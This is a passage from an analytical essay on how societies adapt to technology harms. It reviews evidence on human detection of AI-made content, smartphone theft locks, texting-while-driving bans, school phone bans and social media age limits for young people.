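Users sometimes coordinate without a law. Since 2017, an American campaign called Wait Until 8th has asked parents to promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about age fourteen. The promise takes effect only when at least ten families with children in the same school grade have signed, so no child is the only one without a phone. Over 145,000 families have joined. But this took much more than learning from use, because somebody had to design the scheme and recruit families.

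### Does continued use show that people are content?

An economist might object that users have nothing to adapt to here. Billions of people use social media every day, leaving is free, and nearly all of them stay. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, meaning value beyond what they pay. They put the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across all American users. In their experiment, about 42% of participants did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones, and only 19% thought their phone made their life worse. In an earlier version of the deactivation study, Allcott and colleagues judged that users' errors in valuing Facebook were probably small compared with the benefit they got from it.

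This objection is a good reason to doubt that most adults are badly harmed and cannot see it. The effects on well-being are small, and *Digital Addiction* estimates from its model that more than two-thirds of use would remain if everyone had perfect self-control.

But the surplus figures measure how much a person would need to be paid to leave the platform while everyone else stays. They therefore count avoiding being left out as a benefit of the platform, an effect that Bursztyn and colleagues tried to exclude. Continued use shows that people prefer staying to leaving while others stay, but not that they are glad the platform exists or would choose in advance to use it as much. The published version of the deactivation study also differs somewhat from the earlier one. It suggests that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus, because people valued Facebook less after a month away.

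### Telling AI-made content from real

People have a strong private reason to learn to be careful with AI-made text, images and voices. Someone who sends money to a cloned voice loses her own money, and she can become more careful without waiting for anyone else. But she usually lacks feedback, because people don't notice the fakes that fool them.

Untrained people are poor at spotting fakes. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written self-descriptions 50% to 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners recognized an AI voice as artificial about 60% of the time and mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time.

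Several researchers have tested whether practice or training helps people spot fakes. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, had 110 people judge real and fake videos, told them the answer after each one, and showed them the same videos again. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged voice clips and saw the answer every time. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports on a 30-minute course in spotting AI images, and *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports on a short session about AI-made faces.

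| Study | Material | Change in accuracy with practice or training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hashmi and colleagues | Videos, two collections | 63.3% to 68.0%; 59.5% to 68.2% |
| Müller and Choong | Voices | 67.0% in the first five rounds; 71.0% among people who played more than 15 |
| *Generative AI Literacy Training* | Images | up 9 percentage points |
| *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* | Faces | 2.8 points better than an untrained group |

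The gains are modest given the favourable conditions. Hashmi and colleagues' participants had already heard the right answer for every video and still got almost a third wrong. Afterwards, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 points. In the voice game, people stopped improving after about twenty rounds, and some of the apparent gain may come from better listeners playing for longer. Intelligence analysts had no measurable advantage in spotting AI images. People may learn even less when they aren't given the answer after each attempt. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports that more exposure to mixed human and AI writing online does not improve detection, and may make AI text seem more human.

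Frequent users of language models are much better at recognising AI text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to label 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI-written. Frequent users were very accurate without training, and the majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one article. They remained accurate even when the researchers had paraphrased the AI text to disguise it. This is probably because people who write with a model know which sentences came from it, so they see thousands of correctly labelled examples in their ordinary work. That fits the feedback condition well, though people who write a lot may also just be more attentive readers.

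Practice can also make people more likely to distrust what is real. Müller and Choong compared their results with a 2021 version of the same game. Listeners recognised fake voices about as often as before (71.2%, against 72.9%), but accepted real voices only 64.1% of the time, down from 72.7%. The later game used partly different real recordings, which may explain some of the drop. The training on AI-made faces similarly made people better at catching fakes but worse at recognising real faces. The image course had the opposite effect, and most of its benefit came from people mistaking fewer real images for fakes. People who call more things fake will catch more fakes without getting better at telling real from fake, much as Benway's participants avoided advertisements but also skipped information they needed.

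The fakes also keep changing. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a study in which detection rates fell substantially for images from more advanced models. In the voice game, people caught about 75% of clips from an older type of system but only 61% of those from commercial services, which are among the easiest for a fraudster to use. Small steps in capability might let people keep up if the telltale signs carried over from one model to the next. Russell and colleagues' readers could spot text from three 2024 models, so models from the same period share some signs, but what people learn stays useful only if those signs also appear in later models.

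## Rules and devices aimed at one visible harm from smartphones

Careful habits give smartphone users little protection from harm that other people cause. A cautious owner can still have her phone stolen, a driver cannot make the driver behind her stop texting, and a pupil who ignores her own phone still sits among classmates using theirs. Phone makers, legislatures and schools had to respond, and each response targeted one easily recognised act while leaving other smartphone use alone.

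### Stolen phones

Smartphones were easy to snatch and resell. *Can 'kill switch' laws stop the rise in phone theft?* (The Christian Science Monitor) reports that American phone thefts nearly doubled from 2012 to 2013, and cites a federal estimate that one robbery in three involved a mobile device. In 2013 the New York attorney general and the San Francisco district attorney started a campaign to make the industry build a remedy for theft into its phones. London's mayor joined in August (Mayor of London, *Boris Johnson Joins International "Secure Our Smartphones" Initiative*, 2013). In September Apple added a feature called Activation Lock to the iPhone's software.

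Before Activation Lock, a thief could erase an iPhone and sell it as an ordinary second-hand phone. The lock ties the phone to its owner's Apple account through a record on Apple's servers. When someone tries to set up the erased phone, it has to contact Apple, and it won't work until that person enters the original owner's password. Without the password, the phone is only useful to the thief for parts. The lock also protects some people who never switch it on, because a thief in the street can't tell which iPhones have it.

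California then made such locks compulsory. A state senator introduced the bill in February 2014 and the governor signed it on 25 August. According to MacRumors' *California Law Now Requires All Smartphones to Have Built-In Kill Switches* (2014), the lock had to survive a full reset and stop anyone but the authorised user from reactivating the phone on a wireless network. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) explained that the law applied to phones made from 1 July 2015 and that owners could switch the lock off. Manufacturers indicated that most phones sold in the United States would meet the standard, since they did not want to make a special model for California.

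Smartphone thefts fell quickly after Apple introduced the lock. Fortune's *Those ‘kill switches’ on smartphones are working* (2015) reports that iPhone thefts dropped by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York in the following year. The Register's *Now not even muggers want your iPhone* (2015) gives the same percentages for a longer period, January 2013 to December 2014, so the speed of the fall is uncertain. It also reports that thefts of all smartphones fell by 27% in San Francisco and 16% in New York over that period, and by 40% in London in the year to October 2014.

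The best evidence that the lock caused the fall comes from comparing brands. After Apple introduced it, iPhone thefts in San Francisco dropped by 38%, while robberies of Samsung phones, which did not yet have a lock, rose by 12%. Better policing or a general decline in crime should have reduced both. The comparison also shows that some thieves changed targets, as New York's attorney general concluded in WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014). Google and Microsoft were adding their own locks, according to the same report. Total smartphone thefts still fell, so the switch to other brands offset only part of the drop in iPhone thefts.

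California's law deserves less of the credit, since most of this happened before it took effect. The prospect of a law may have led Google and Microsoft to act sooner, though nobody can measure how much sooner. CalWatchdog's *Smartphone kill-switch mandate takes effect* (2015) cites Consumer Reports estimates that thieves took phones from 3.1 million Americans in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014. Smartphone ownership was rising, so the risk per phone fell by more than the total, which counts as adaptation.

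It did not last everywhere. London's Metropolitan Police recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024. By then the force had examined what happened to 4,177 stolen iPhones, as reported in its *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts*. Activation Lock was on in 70% of them, yet 84% later connected to Apple's network, mostly from abroad and most often from Algeria and China. So at least 54% connected despite having the lock on. A connection doesn't prove that anyone could use the phone normally, and the police were still working with Apple to understand the data. But according to BOL News' *Apple collaboration helps cut London iPhone theft by 18%, police say*, criminals could get around the lock with illicit software that reset stolen iPhones so that they looked new. Some dealers instead broke phones up for parts, which an activation lock does little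 to prevent.

This remedy took longer. The Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* describes two and a half years of campaigning, during which the commissioner threatened to ask the government to legislate. In 2026 Apple strengthened its security worldwide and began sharing information about stolen phones with the police. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) reports 39,793 offences from January to August 2026, 19% fewer than in the same months of 2025.

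It is hard to say how much of that fall is due to Apple, because offences had already dropped by 12% in 2025, before the change. The police were also making hundreds of arrests and raiding shops at the same time, and in Westminster, where they concentrated their efforts, thefts fell by almost half. Nobody has published a comparison between brands like the one from San Francisco. Thieves are adjusting again. The police say some now pose as trusted organisations, or threaten victims, to get the passwords that unlock a stolen phone.

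A technical fix against theft needs upkeep because it gives criminals a reason to look for a way round it. Slow diffusion does not help with this, because thieves also get more time. By 2024 nearly everyone had owned a smartphone for years, and thieves had had as long as Apple to study its lock.

### Texting at the wheel

Texting while driving killed an estimated 2,700 Americans a year in the mid-2000s, according to one study cited by the blog Conversable Economist (2013). States banned it quickly by the standards of American state law. The first bans came in 2007, and 33 states had one by January 2012. By June 2014, 44 states and the District of Columbia did, according to The Journalist's Resource.

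Abouk and Adams (2013), in *Texting Bans and Fatal Accidents on Roadways*, tested whether the bans saved lives. They compared changes in fatal crashes from 2007 to 2010 between states that passed bans and states that did not. They concentrated on crashes involving one vehicle with only the driver in it, the kind that a distracted driver is most likely to cause. Bans moderately reduced these crashes if they covered all drivers and made texting a primary offence, which means police can stop a driver for texting alone. Bans had at best no effect where texting was a secondary offence, which police could penalise only after stopping the driver for something else.

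Even under the stronger bans, accidents fell only briefly and typically returned to their earlier level within months. Mother Jones' *Why Texting-While-Driving Bans Don’t Work* (2013) gives the likely explanation, which is that drivers cut back when they hear about the ban, then text once or twice without getting caught and go back to their old habit. Nearly every driver who reads a message arrives safely and without a fine, so drivers learn the wrong lesson from experience, that a crash or a fine is unlikely.

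A year later, Alva Ferdinand and colleagues at the University of Alabama at Birmingham had a more hopeful result, linking primary-enforced texting laws to fewer road deaths. They suggested that states with secondary enforcement could use the finding to argue for stricter laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Primary-Enforced Texting Laws Save Drivers’ Lives* (2014). In both studies, how a state enforced its ban mattered more than whether it had one. Neither study settles how long the benefit lasts. Abouk and Adams's data end in 2010, when many bans were only a year or two old, so they cannot show whether sustained enforcement would eventually have changed drivers' habits.

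A ban on texting is also hard to enforce. An officer who sees a driver tapping a screen usually can't tell whether she is texting or dialling, and in many states dialling was legal. Some states banned any use of a handheld phone, which should be easier to police because the officer only has to see the phone in the driver's hand. But these bans cover only the phone use that police can see, and a driver who obeys one can still be distracted by a hands-free call. The Journalist's Resource points out that in 2014 no state banned hands-free phones for all drivers, although research had shown that they were no safer than handheld ones.

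### Phones in the classroom

Many schools restricted phone use without waiting for a legislature to act. *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* (Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025) reports that of 1,341 English secondary schools listed in 2022, 1,245 already prohibited recreational phone use during the school day. The British government did not recommend this until February 2024, in non-binding guidance (Weiss and Bonell, 2025, *Smartphone use and mental health*).

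National bans on phones in schools came slowly at first. France passed one in 2018. By June 2023, 24% of countries had a national ban, according to UNESCO figures in Business Today (2026). The share rose to 40% by early 2025 and 58% by March 2026. Saudi Arabia, however, reversed its ban after disability groups objected that some pupils need their phones for medical reasons, according to the World Education Blog's *To ban or not to ban?* (2025).

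In the United States, Florida passed the first statewide school phone ban in May 2023. It covered only lesson time, but a second law in 2025 extended it to the whole day in elementary and middle schools (Figlio and Özek, 2026). By November 2026, at least 40 states had banned or restricted phones in schools (Barshay, 2026, *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*).

#### England and Florida

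Two studies from 2025 appear to disagree about whether the bans work. Goodyear and colleagues compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 across 20 English schools that restricted phones and 10 that allowed them at certain times or places. Pupils in restrictive schools used their phones about 40 minutes less during school hours, but there was no evidence that they used them less over the whole weekday. Their mental wellbeing was no better either. After adjustment for differences between the schools, they scored 0.48 points lower on a scale from 14 to 70 (95% confidence interval from 2.05 lower to 1.06 higher). The researchers had treated 3 points as the smallest difference that matters, so a meaningful benefit is unlikely, at least for bans of this kind.

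Figlio and Özek (2025), in *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*, studied one of the ten largest school districts in the United States, where pupils had to keep phones in their bags all day from August 2023. Because every school had the ban, they compared the third of schools where pupils had used phones most before it with the third where pupils had used them least, looking at both groups before and after the ban. They estimated pupils' earlier use at each school from phone location data, subtracting the activity on days when only staff were present.

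In the first year, suspensions rose 12% more in the high-use schools, and in-school suspensions of Black students by about 30%. In the second year, most of this difference faded, and test scores rose 0.6 percentiles more than in the low-use schools. On the spring tests, which count the most, the gain was 1.1 percentiles. Unexcused absences also fell, which may explain nearly half of the test-score gain in middle and high schools. These estimates are probably too low, because the ban also affected the low-use schools.

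The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the English study was mainly about wellbeing, which the Florida study did not measure. Teachers in the English study also reported whether pupils were below target in English and mathematics, but the estimates were much too imprecise to detect a gain of half a percentile. The researchers also observed the schools only after the policies were in place. Schools with more trouble from phones may be more likely to restrict them, and data from a single point in time can't separate the effect of that trouble from the effect of the rule.

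Of the 20 restrictive English schools, 16 only required pupils to keep phones switched off in their bags. The Florida district had much the same rule, so the weakness of the English bans is not enough to explain their results. The district also had a date, 4 September 2023, after which schools began to punish pupils who broke the rule.

#### The national studies of 2026

Two larger American studies examined a stricter measure, a magnetic pouch that keeps each pupil's phone locked away from arrival until they leave. Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, compared schools across the country that adopted pouches with similar schools that did not, using sales records from the largest supplier. Teachers in the adopting schools reported that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%. Recorded phone activity on school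 grounds, including on adults' phones, had fallen about 30% by the third year.

The pouches clearly worked as designed, but average test scores hardly changed. Allcott and colleagues could rule out an average improvement of more than about 0.008 standard deviations over three years. Scores rose slightly in high schools and fell slightly in middle schools. Pupils' wellbeing fell by about 0.2 standard deviations in the year of adoption, then rose to 0.16 above its starting point by the second year after adoption. Suspensions rose by about 16% at first, but the increase then faded, as it had in Florida. Few schools had used pouches for long, so the later improvement may partly reflect which schools adopted them early.

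In *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth*, Burland, Carminucci and colleagues (2026) followed about 3.3 million individual students in 4,600 schools instead of school averages. They found that pouches added about 0.01 standard deviations a year to growth in reading and mathematics, which they equate to one or two weeks of teaching. Barshay gives the figure as 0.0087 and calls the gain "teeny-tiny", because education researchers usually consider even 0.1 standard deviations small. Thomas Kane, a co-author of the study, answered that a pouch costs about $25, while tutoring can cost thousands of dollars per student.

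Near the middle of the distribution, 0.01 standard deviations moves a student by about 0.4 of a percentile. The measured gains are therefore all small: Burland and colleagues found roughly a third of a percentile a year, Allcott and colleagues found at most a third, and the Florida study found 0.6. The main disagreement is about whether the gain accumulates. Burland and colleagues see signs that it continues after the first year. If students gained 0.0087 standard deviations every year, they would be about 0.017 ahead on average over three years, twice the largest gain consistent with Allcott and colleagues' results. School averages would rise more slowly, because each year's new pupils would have missed the earlier gains, so the two studies may be compatible. A few more years of data should settle whether the gain accumulates.

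Results from other countries are mixed too. Allcott and colleagues cite studies that found higher scores after bans in England, Spain and Rio de Janeiro, better grades for girls in Norway, and no academic effect in Sweden. IRTIS's *A Ban on Mobile Phones in Schools Is Not a Universal Solution* (2026) summarises an analysis of 21 countries that linked bans to less distraction but, in several countries, to more disruption in lessons. The disruption may come from bored pupils who bother their classmates when they don't have their phones.

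### What made these responses possible

The table's lags for the three harms are approximate, and the starting dates involve some judgement. For theft, the starting date is the year the rise became obvious. For texting, it is the period covered by the estimate of 2,700 deaths, though researchers may have calculated that estimate later. For schools, it is the date of a 2016 study by Beland and Murphy, which found that bans in English schools raised test scores, particularly among low achievers.

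| Harm | First good evidence | First major response | Wider rules | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft | 2013 | Apple's lock, September 2013 | California's law in force, July 2015 | Months, then about 2 years |
| Texting at the wheel | Mid-2000s | First state bans, 2007 | 44 states by June 2014 | About 2 years, then about 9 |
| Phones in class | 2016 | France, 2018 | 58% of countries by March 2026 | 2 years, then 10 |

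These lags are short compared with the half-century that American workers waited for accident compensation. One reason is that someone already had the authority to act. A head teacher can ban phones in her school immediately, traffic police already stop drivers for other offences, and Apple could change the software on its own phones without asking anyone. The measures were also cheap, and none required companies to find a new way of making money. It also helped that people could recognise the act they wanted to stop, so nobody needed a long study to establish that a thief had taken a phone or that a pupil was watching videos in a mathematics lesson.

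Slow diffusion explains much less. Theft rose more abruptly than the other harms, yet it got the quickest response. School bans came after most of the diffusion had happened, the opposite of what one would expect if gradual spread were driving the response. Surveys cited by Figlio and Özek found that 67% of American teenagers had a smartphone in 2015 and 88% in 2021, but the first statewide ban came in 2023. Legislators also did not wait for better evidence. About 30 American states had already adopted or recommended restrictions by October 2025, when Figlio and Özek wrote that they knew of no causal study before theirs of a national, state or district ban.

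The years before the laws were of some use because individual schools tried bans that researchers could study. The slow spread of smartphones gave them time for this, but a school could have run the same experiment just as well if every pupil had received a phone in the same year.

Once the rules existed, results depended on how closely the banned act matched the harm. People steal phones for their resale value, and a working lock removes most of it, so thefts fell until criminals found a way to restore that value. A texting ban deters drivers only if they expect police to enforce it. School pouches stopped most phone use in class, but low scores and poor wellbeing have many other causes, and pupils get their phones back at the end of the day. Goodyear and colleagues found that pupils who spent more time on their phones over the whole week had worse wellbeing, though the phones may not be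 the cause. A school rule covers only a small part of that time, and governments that want to limit the rest have turned to measures such as minimum ages for social media.

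## New law for a disputed harm: social media and young people

The world's first national minimum age for social media took effect in Australia on 10 December 2025, almost 22 years after Facebook launched at Harvard. It is harder to link a teenager's depression to a technology than it is to link a phone theft to one, and researchers still disagree about whether social media is an important cause. That disagreement explains much, but not all, of the delay.

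### The rules that came before Facebook

Two American laws from the 1990s shaped how social media companies treated children. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a website is not legally the publisher of what its users post, so someone harmed by a post can usually sue its author but not the site. Congress had message boards in mind, and courts later extended the protection to companies whose software chooses which posts each user sees.

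The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The requirement applies to sites aimed at children and to sites whose operators know a user is under 13. Most platforms responded by banning younger children and asking new users for a date of birth, which a child could make up. In 2011, danah boyd and colleagues found that many American parents had knowingly helped their underage children join Facebook.

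The Federal Trade Commission did enforce the law. In September 2006, the month Facebook opened to the general public, the agency fined Xanga, an early social network, $1 million for collecting children's data without consent. But neither law required anyone to find out whether the product itself was bad for children.

### From launch to age limit

American politicians' early worries about social networks were mostly about sexual predators. In July 2006 the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 for a bill to make many schools and libraries block these sites, but it died in the Senate. Facebook had well over a billion users before depression became the main concern. In 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge argued that smartphones and social media were behind a sharp rise in depression among American teenagers. In late 2018, Melissa Hunt and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published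 an experiment with 143 students. Those who limited Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each per day for three weeks became less lonely and depressed than those who used them as usual.

Two disclosures made the companies politically vulnerable. In March 2018, newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. This weakened politicians' trust in the company on matters beyond privacy. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal published internal Facebook research copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. The research also relied on girls' own beliefs about the app's effects, so it could not establish cause. But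 it showed that the company had been studying a possible harm that outsiders had little means of measuring.

By then European governments were working on laws. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to children's wellbeing, among other duties. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect children from material such as posts encouraging suicide or self-harm. Australia requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts.

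The table measures each delay from Facebook's launch in February 2004 and from the Pennsylvania experiment, dated here to December 2018.

| Law | Passed | In force | First penalty | Years from launch to entry into force | Years from the 2018 experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 230 (US) | February 1996 | February 1996 | None, since it limits liability | – | – |
| Children's privacy law (US) | October 1998 | April 2000 | April 2001 | – | – |
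| Digital Services Act (EU) | October 2022 | August 2023 for the largest platforms | December 2025 | 19.5 | 4.7 |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | October 2023 | July 2025 for most duties to children | October 2025 | 21.4 | 6.6 |
| Minimum age (Australia) | November 2024 | December 2025 | None by late October 2026 | 21.8 | 7.0 |

The second starting point is closer to a regulatory lag, but it depends on a judgement about when good evidence first appeared. One small experiment with students is thin evidence about 13-year-olds. Counting from the 2021 disclosures instead would take almost three years off each figure in the last column, and if there is still no good evidence, the lag has not started.

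Enforcement came later still, and the first fines under the EU and British laws were for breaches other than harming children. The EU fined X €120 million for matters such as misleading verification badges, and the British regulator fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its questions.

The delays came at different stages in Britain and Australia. The British government published its plans in April 2019, only months after the experiment, but drafting, parliamentary debate and the regulator's detailed codes took more than six more years. Nearly all of Australia's delay came before the government introduced a bill. Parliament passed it about a week later, in November 2024, and gave the companies a year to prepare.

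The US Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. It would have required platforms to take reasonable care that their design features did not harm minors. The House never voted on it, so the sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. By the end of that year, Congress had still not passed a general law on how platforms must treat children.

### What researchers disagree about

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, made the best-known case for a large effect in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He and Twenge point out that depression and self-harm among teenagers, especially girls, rose in several countries in the early 2010s, just as smartphones and social media became part of teenagers' daily lives. Girls who use social media heavily are also more likely to be depressed than light users.

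In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, psychologists at Cambridge and Oxford, examined surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Researchers can analyse such surveys in thousands of defensible ways, depending on which questions they combine and what they adjust for, so Orben and Przybylski ran the full range. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. Haidt and Twenge objected that this figure combined boys with girls and social media with television. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at about 0.15 to 0.20. By that estimate, social media use explains about 2% to 4% of the variation in girls' wellbeing (the correlation squared), which is five to ten times the earlier figure but still small.

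The two sides therefore disagree less about the size of the correlation than about what it means. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued in a 2024 review of Haidt's book that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more or differently. She and other sceptics also think the rise in recorded depression may have other causes, including changes in how American doctors screen for it. Haidt answers that comparing individuals misses most of the harm. If nearly every girl in a class is on Instagram, one who stays off it still loses the social life that used to happen elsewhere, so she may be no happier than the others.

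The Facebook and Instagram deactivation experiments found small benefits, but they mostly removed scattered individuals from a network that everyone else still used, so they can't settle Haidt's point either. Settling it would require comparing whole communities that got social media at different times.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook's launch at one college after another provides such a comparison, since only students with an email address from a participating college could join. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combines the launch dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey from 2000 to 2008. By September 2005, Facebook had 86 users for every 100 undergraduates at the first hundred colleges, so the study shows what happens when almost everyone joins.

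In its simplest form, their statistical model is

Y = α + δ + β × F

Y is a student's score on an index of poor mental health. α is the usual level in her group of colleges, δ is the level common to all students in that round of the survey, and F is 1 if Facebook had reached her college and 0 if it had not. β is the effect of Facebook. Suppose, using invented numbers, that average scores rise by 5 points at colleges that have just got Facebook and by 3 points over the same months at colleges that don't have it yet. The estimated effect is then 2 points, which is correct only if scores at both sets of colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

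Facebook's arrival worsened the index by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.15). Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a rise in depression from 25 to 27 students in every hundred, and to about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and similar characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness.

The harm also grew with exposure. Among students at the same college in the same survey round, after adjustment for year of study and other characteristics, each extra semester with Facebook added 0.024 standard deviations to the index, or 0.12 over five semesters. If students had been learning to protect themselves, the effect should have flattened or shrunk. Braghieri and colleagues caution that they can observe at most two and a half years of exposure, and that users might still learn to limit the harm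 with more years of experience.

Their explanation for the effect is that Facebook seems to have made students compare themselves unfavourably with others. Those who lived off campus or belonged to no fraternity or sorority suffered more, and Facebook did not correct students' mistaken beliefs about their classmates' social lives. This suggests why students didn't learn much, since a student who takes a stream of party photographs as typical gets no signal that she is wrong.

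#### Did later colleges suffer less?

If people had adapted, the harm should have been smaller at colleges that got Facebook later, but Braghieri and colleagues did not test this. The closest evidence is a robustness check in which they left out one group of colleges at a time.

| Colleges left out, by date of Facebook's arrival | Overall effect (standard deviations) | Effect per semester |
| --- | --- | --- |
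| None | 0.085 | 0.020 |
| Spring 2004 | 0.059 | 0.015 |
| Autumn 2004 | 0.096 | 0.017 |
| Spring 2005 | 0.094 | 0.020 |
| After spring 2005 | 0.084 | 0.023 |

Both estimates fall when the earliest colleges are excluded, and the effect per semester rises slightly when the latest ones are excluded. Adaptation would produce this pattern, but so could chance, since Braghieri and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the estimates from one another. The earliest colleges were also the most selective, and their students had worse mental health before Facebook existed, so Facebook might have harmed those students more for that reason alone.

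The method is weakest for the last colleges to get Facebook, which matter most for the question of adaptation because their students had the longest warning. No colleges without Facebook remained to compare them with, so nobody can cleanly measure its effect on those students. Even they had only about eighteen months of warning, and hardly anyone suspected at the time that Facebook might be harmful. Comparing countries where a platform arrived several years apart would be a better test of adaptation.

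#### How far to trust the estimate

In *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), Dean Eckles, a former Facebook researcher, casts doubt on the study's main result. He points out that the clearest comparisons are between students at places like Harvard and Duke and students at community colleges. The first and last groups to get Facebook already differed in mental health by about as much as the estimated effect, which makes it harder to believe that they would otherwise have moved in parallel. Without either group, the overall estimate is no longer statistically significant. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin replied that leaving out the first group could bias the estimate downwards, because its students were at higher risk and had used Facebook longest. Eckles sees the higher risk as another reason to doubt the parallel trends.

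His objection is weaker against the comparison of students within the same college, which he did not examine. That comparison also found harm, and it does not assume that different colleges follow parallel trends. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that Facebook in 2005 made students' mental health somewhat worse. It is much weaker evidence about today's platforms, because Facebook then had no central feed of posts. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among students from 2000 to 2019, but only by assuming that its effect per student stayed constant. Adaptation would have reduced that effect, and more absorbing designs would have increased it.

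### How doubt lengthened the delay

American courts have delayed laws because of scientific doubt about harm. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed at best a correlation with aggression and did not prove that the games caused it. A state that restricts what young people can see or say online may have to meet a similar standard. In August 2023 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law requiring age checks and parental consent for social media, the day before it was to take effect. Other courts have let some state laws go ahead, so doubt about causes doesn't always stop a law, but companies can litigate over it for years.

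Changes in the products added to the doubt. Facebook introduced its central feed in September 2006, just as the college rollout ended. Later platforms added endless scrolling and short videos chosen by software. Releasing a technology in small steps makes its effects harder to establish, because a careful study takes years, and by the time it appears a company can fairly answer that it describes an older product.

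Legislators also can't easily require a fix for the harmful feature if nobody knows whether the damage comes from comparing oneself with others, lost sleep, strangers' messages or particular videos. An age limit avoids that problem by barring young people from having accounts at all. But it also takes away whatever was harmless or useful, which gives more people a reason to oppose it.

### What the American juries decided

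A court can rule on one person's injury without settling whether social media harms young people in general. In a civil trial, jurors decide only whether a company's conduct more likely than not contributed substantially to that injury. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury had reached a verdict against Meta the day before. The woman in Los Angeles had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial began.

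Her lawyers avoided Section 230 by blaming the companies' design choices rather than what users posted. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the jury found the services were designed to be addictive. The judge upheld the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A higher court could still decide that the design cannot be separated from the content it delivers.

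The award was $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta alone took in that much about every twenty minutes in 2024, so one such verdict gives it little reason to redesign anything. The case matters more as a bellwether, an early trial in a large group of similar lawsuits that helps both sides estimate what the rest are worth. If juries keep finding for the plaintiffs, the total could become large enough to make the companies change their products before Congress requires it. The verdict does not resolve the researchers' dispute, because a jury can be right that a platform harmed one heavy user even if the average effect on teenagers is close to zero.

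### Australia's first year

Australia's law puts the duty on platforms and sets no penalty for children or parents. Early official figures showed about 4.7 million accounts removed, deactivated or restricted, according to Social Media Today. That is more than two accounts for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so many of them were probably duplicates or no longer in use.

Surveys of children give a better idea of what changed. For *Early days, early insights* (2026), Australia's regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed families just before the rule took effect and surveyed some of them again about three months later. The main analysis covers 803 children aged 10 to 15, according to the CADE Project's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*, which also gives the figures for overall use.

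| Measure | Before | Three months after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who use social media at all | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who say most kids their age use it | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who say those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing or offline activities, which is unsurprising because so few had stopped using social media. Half of those who still had an account (50.2%) said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had estimated their age wrongly. Few needed a workaround such as disguising their location. *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, from the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center, the regulator's academic partner, treats the failure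 to ask as the most important result because it concerns the platforms' behaviour rather than the children's.

The change in what children think their friends are doing may matter more in the long run. Earlier experiments with American students found that many stay on a platform mainly because everyone else is there. If fewer children believe everyone else is there, leaving becomes easier. The rise in the share of parents who don't know what their children are doing is less welcome, since some children may now be using social media where their parents can't see it.

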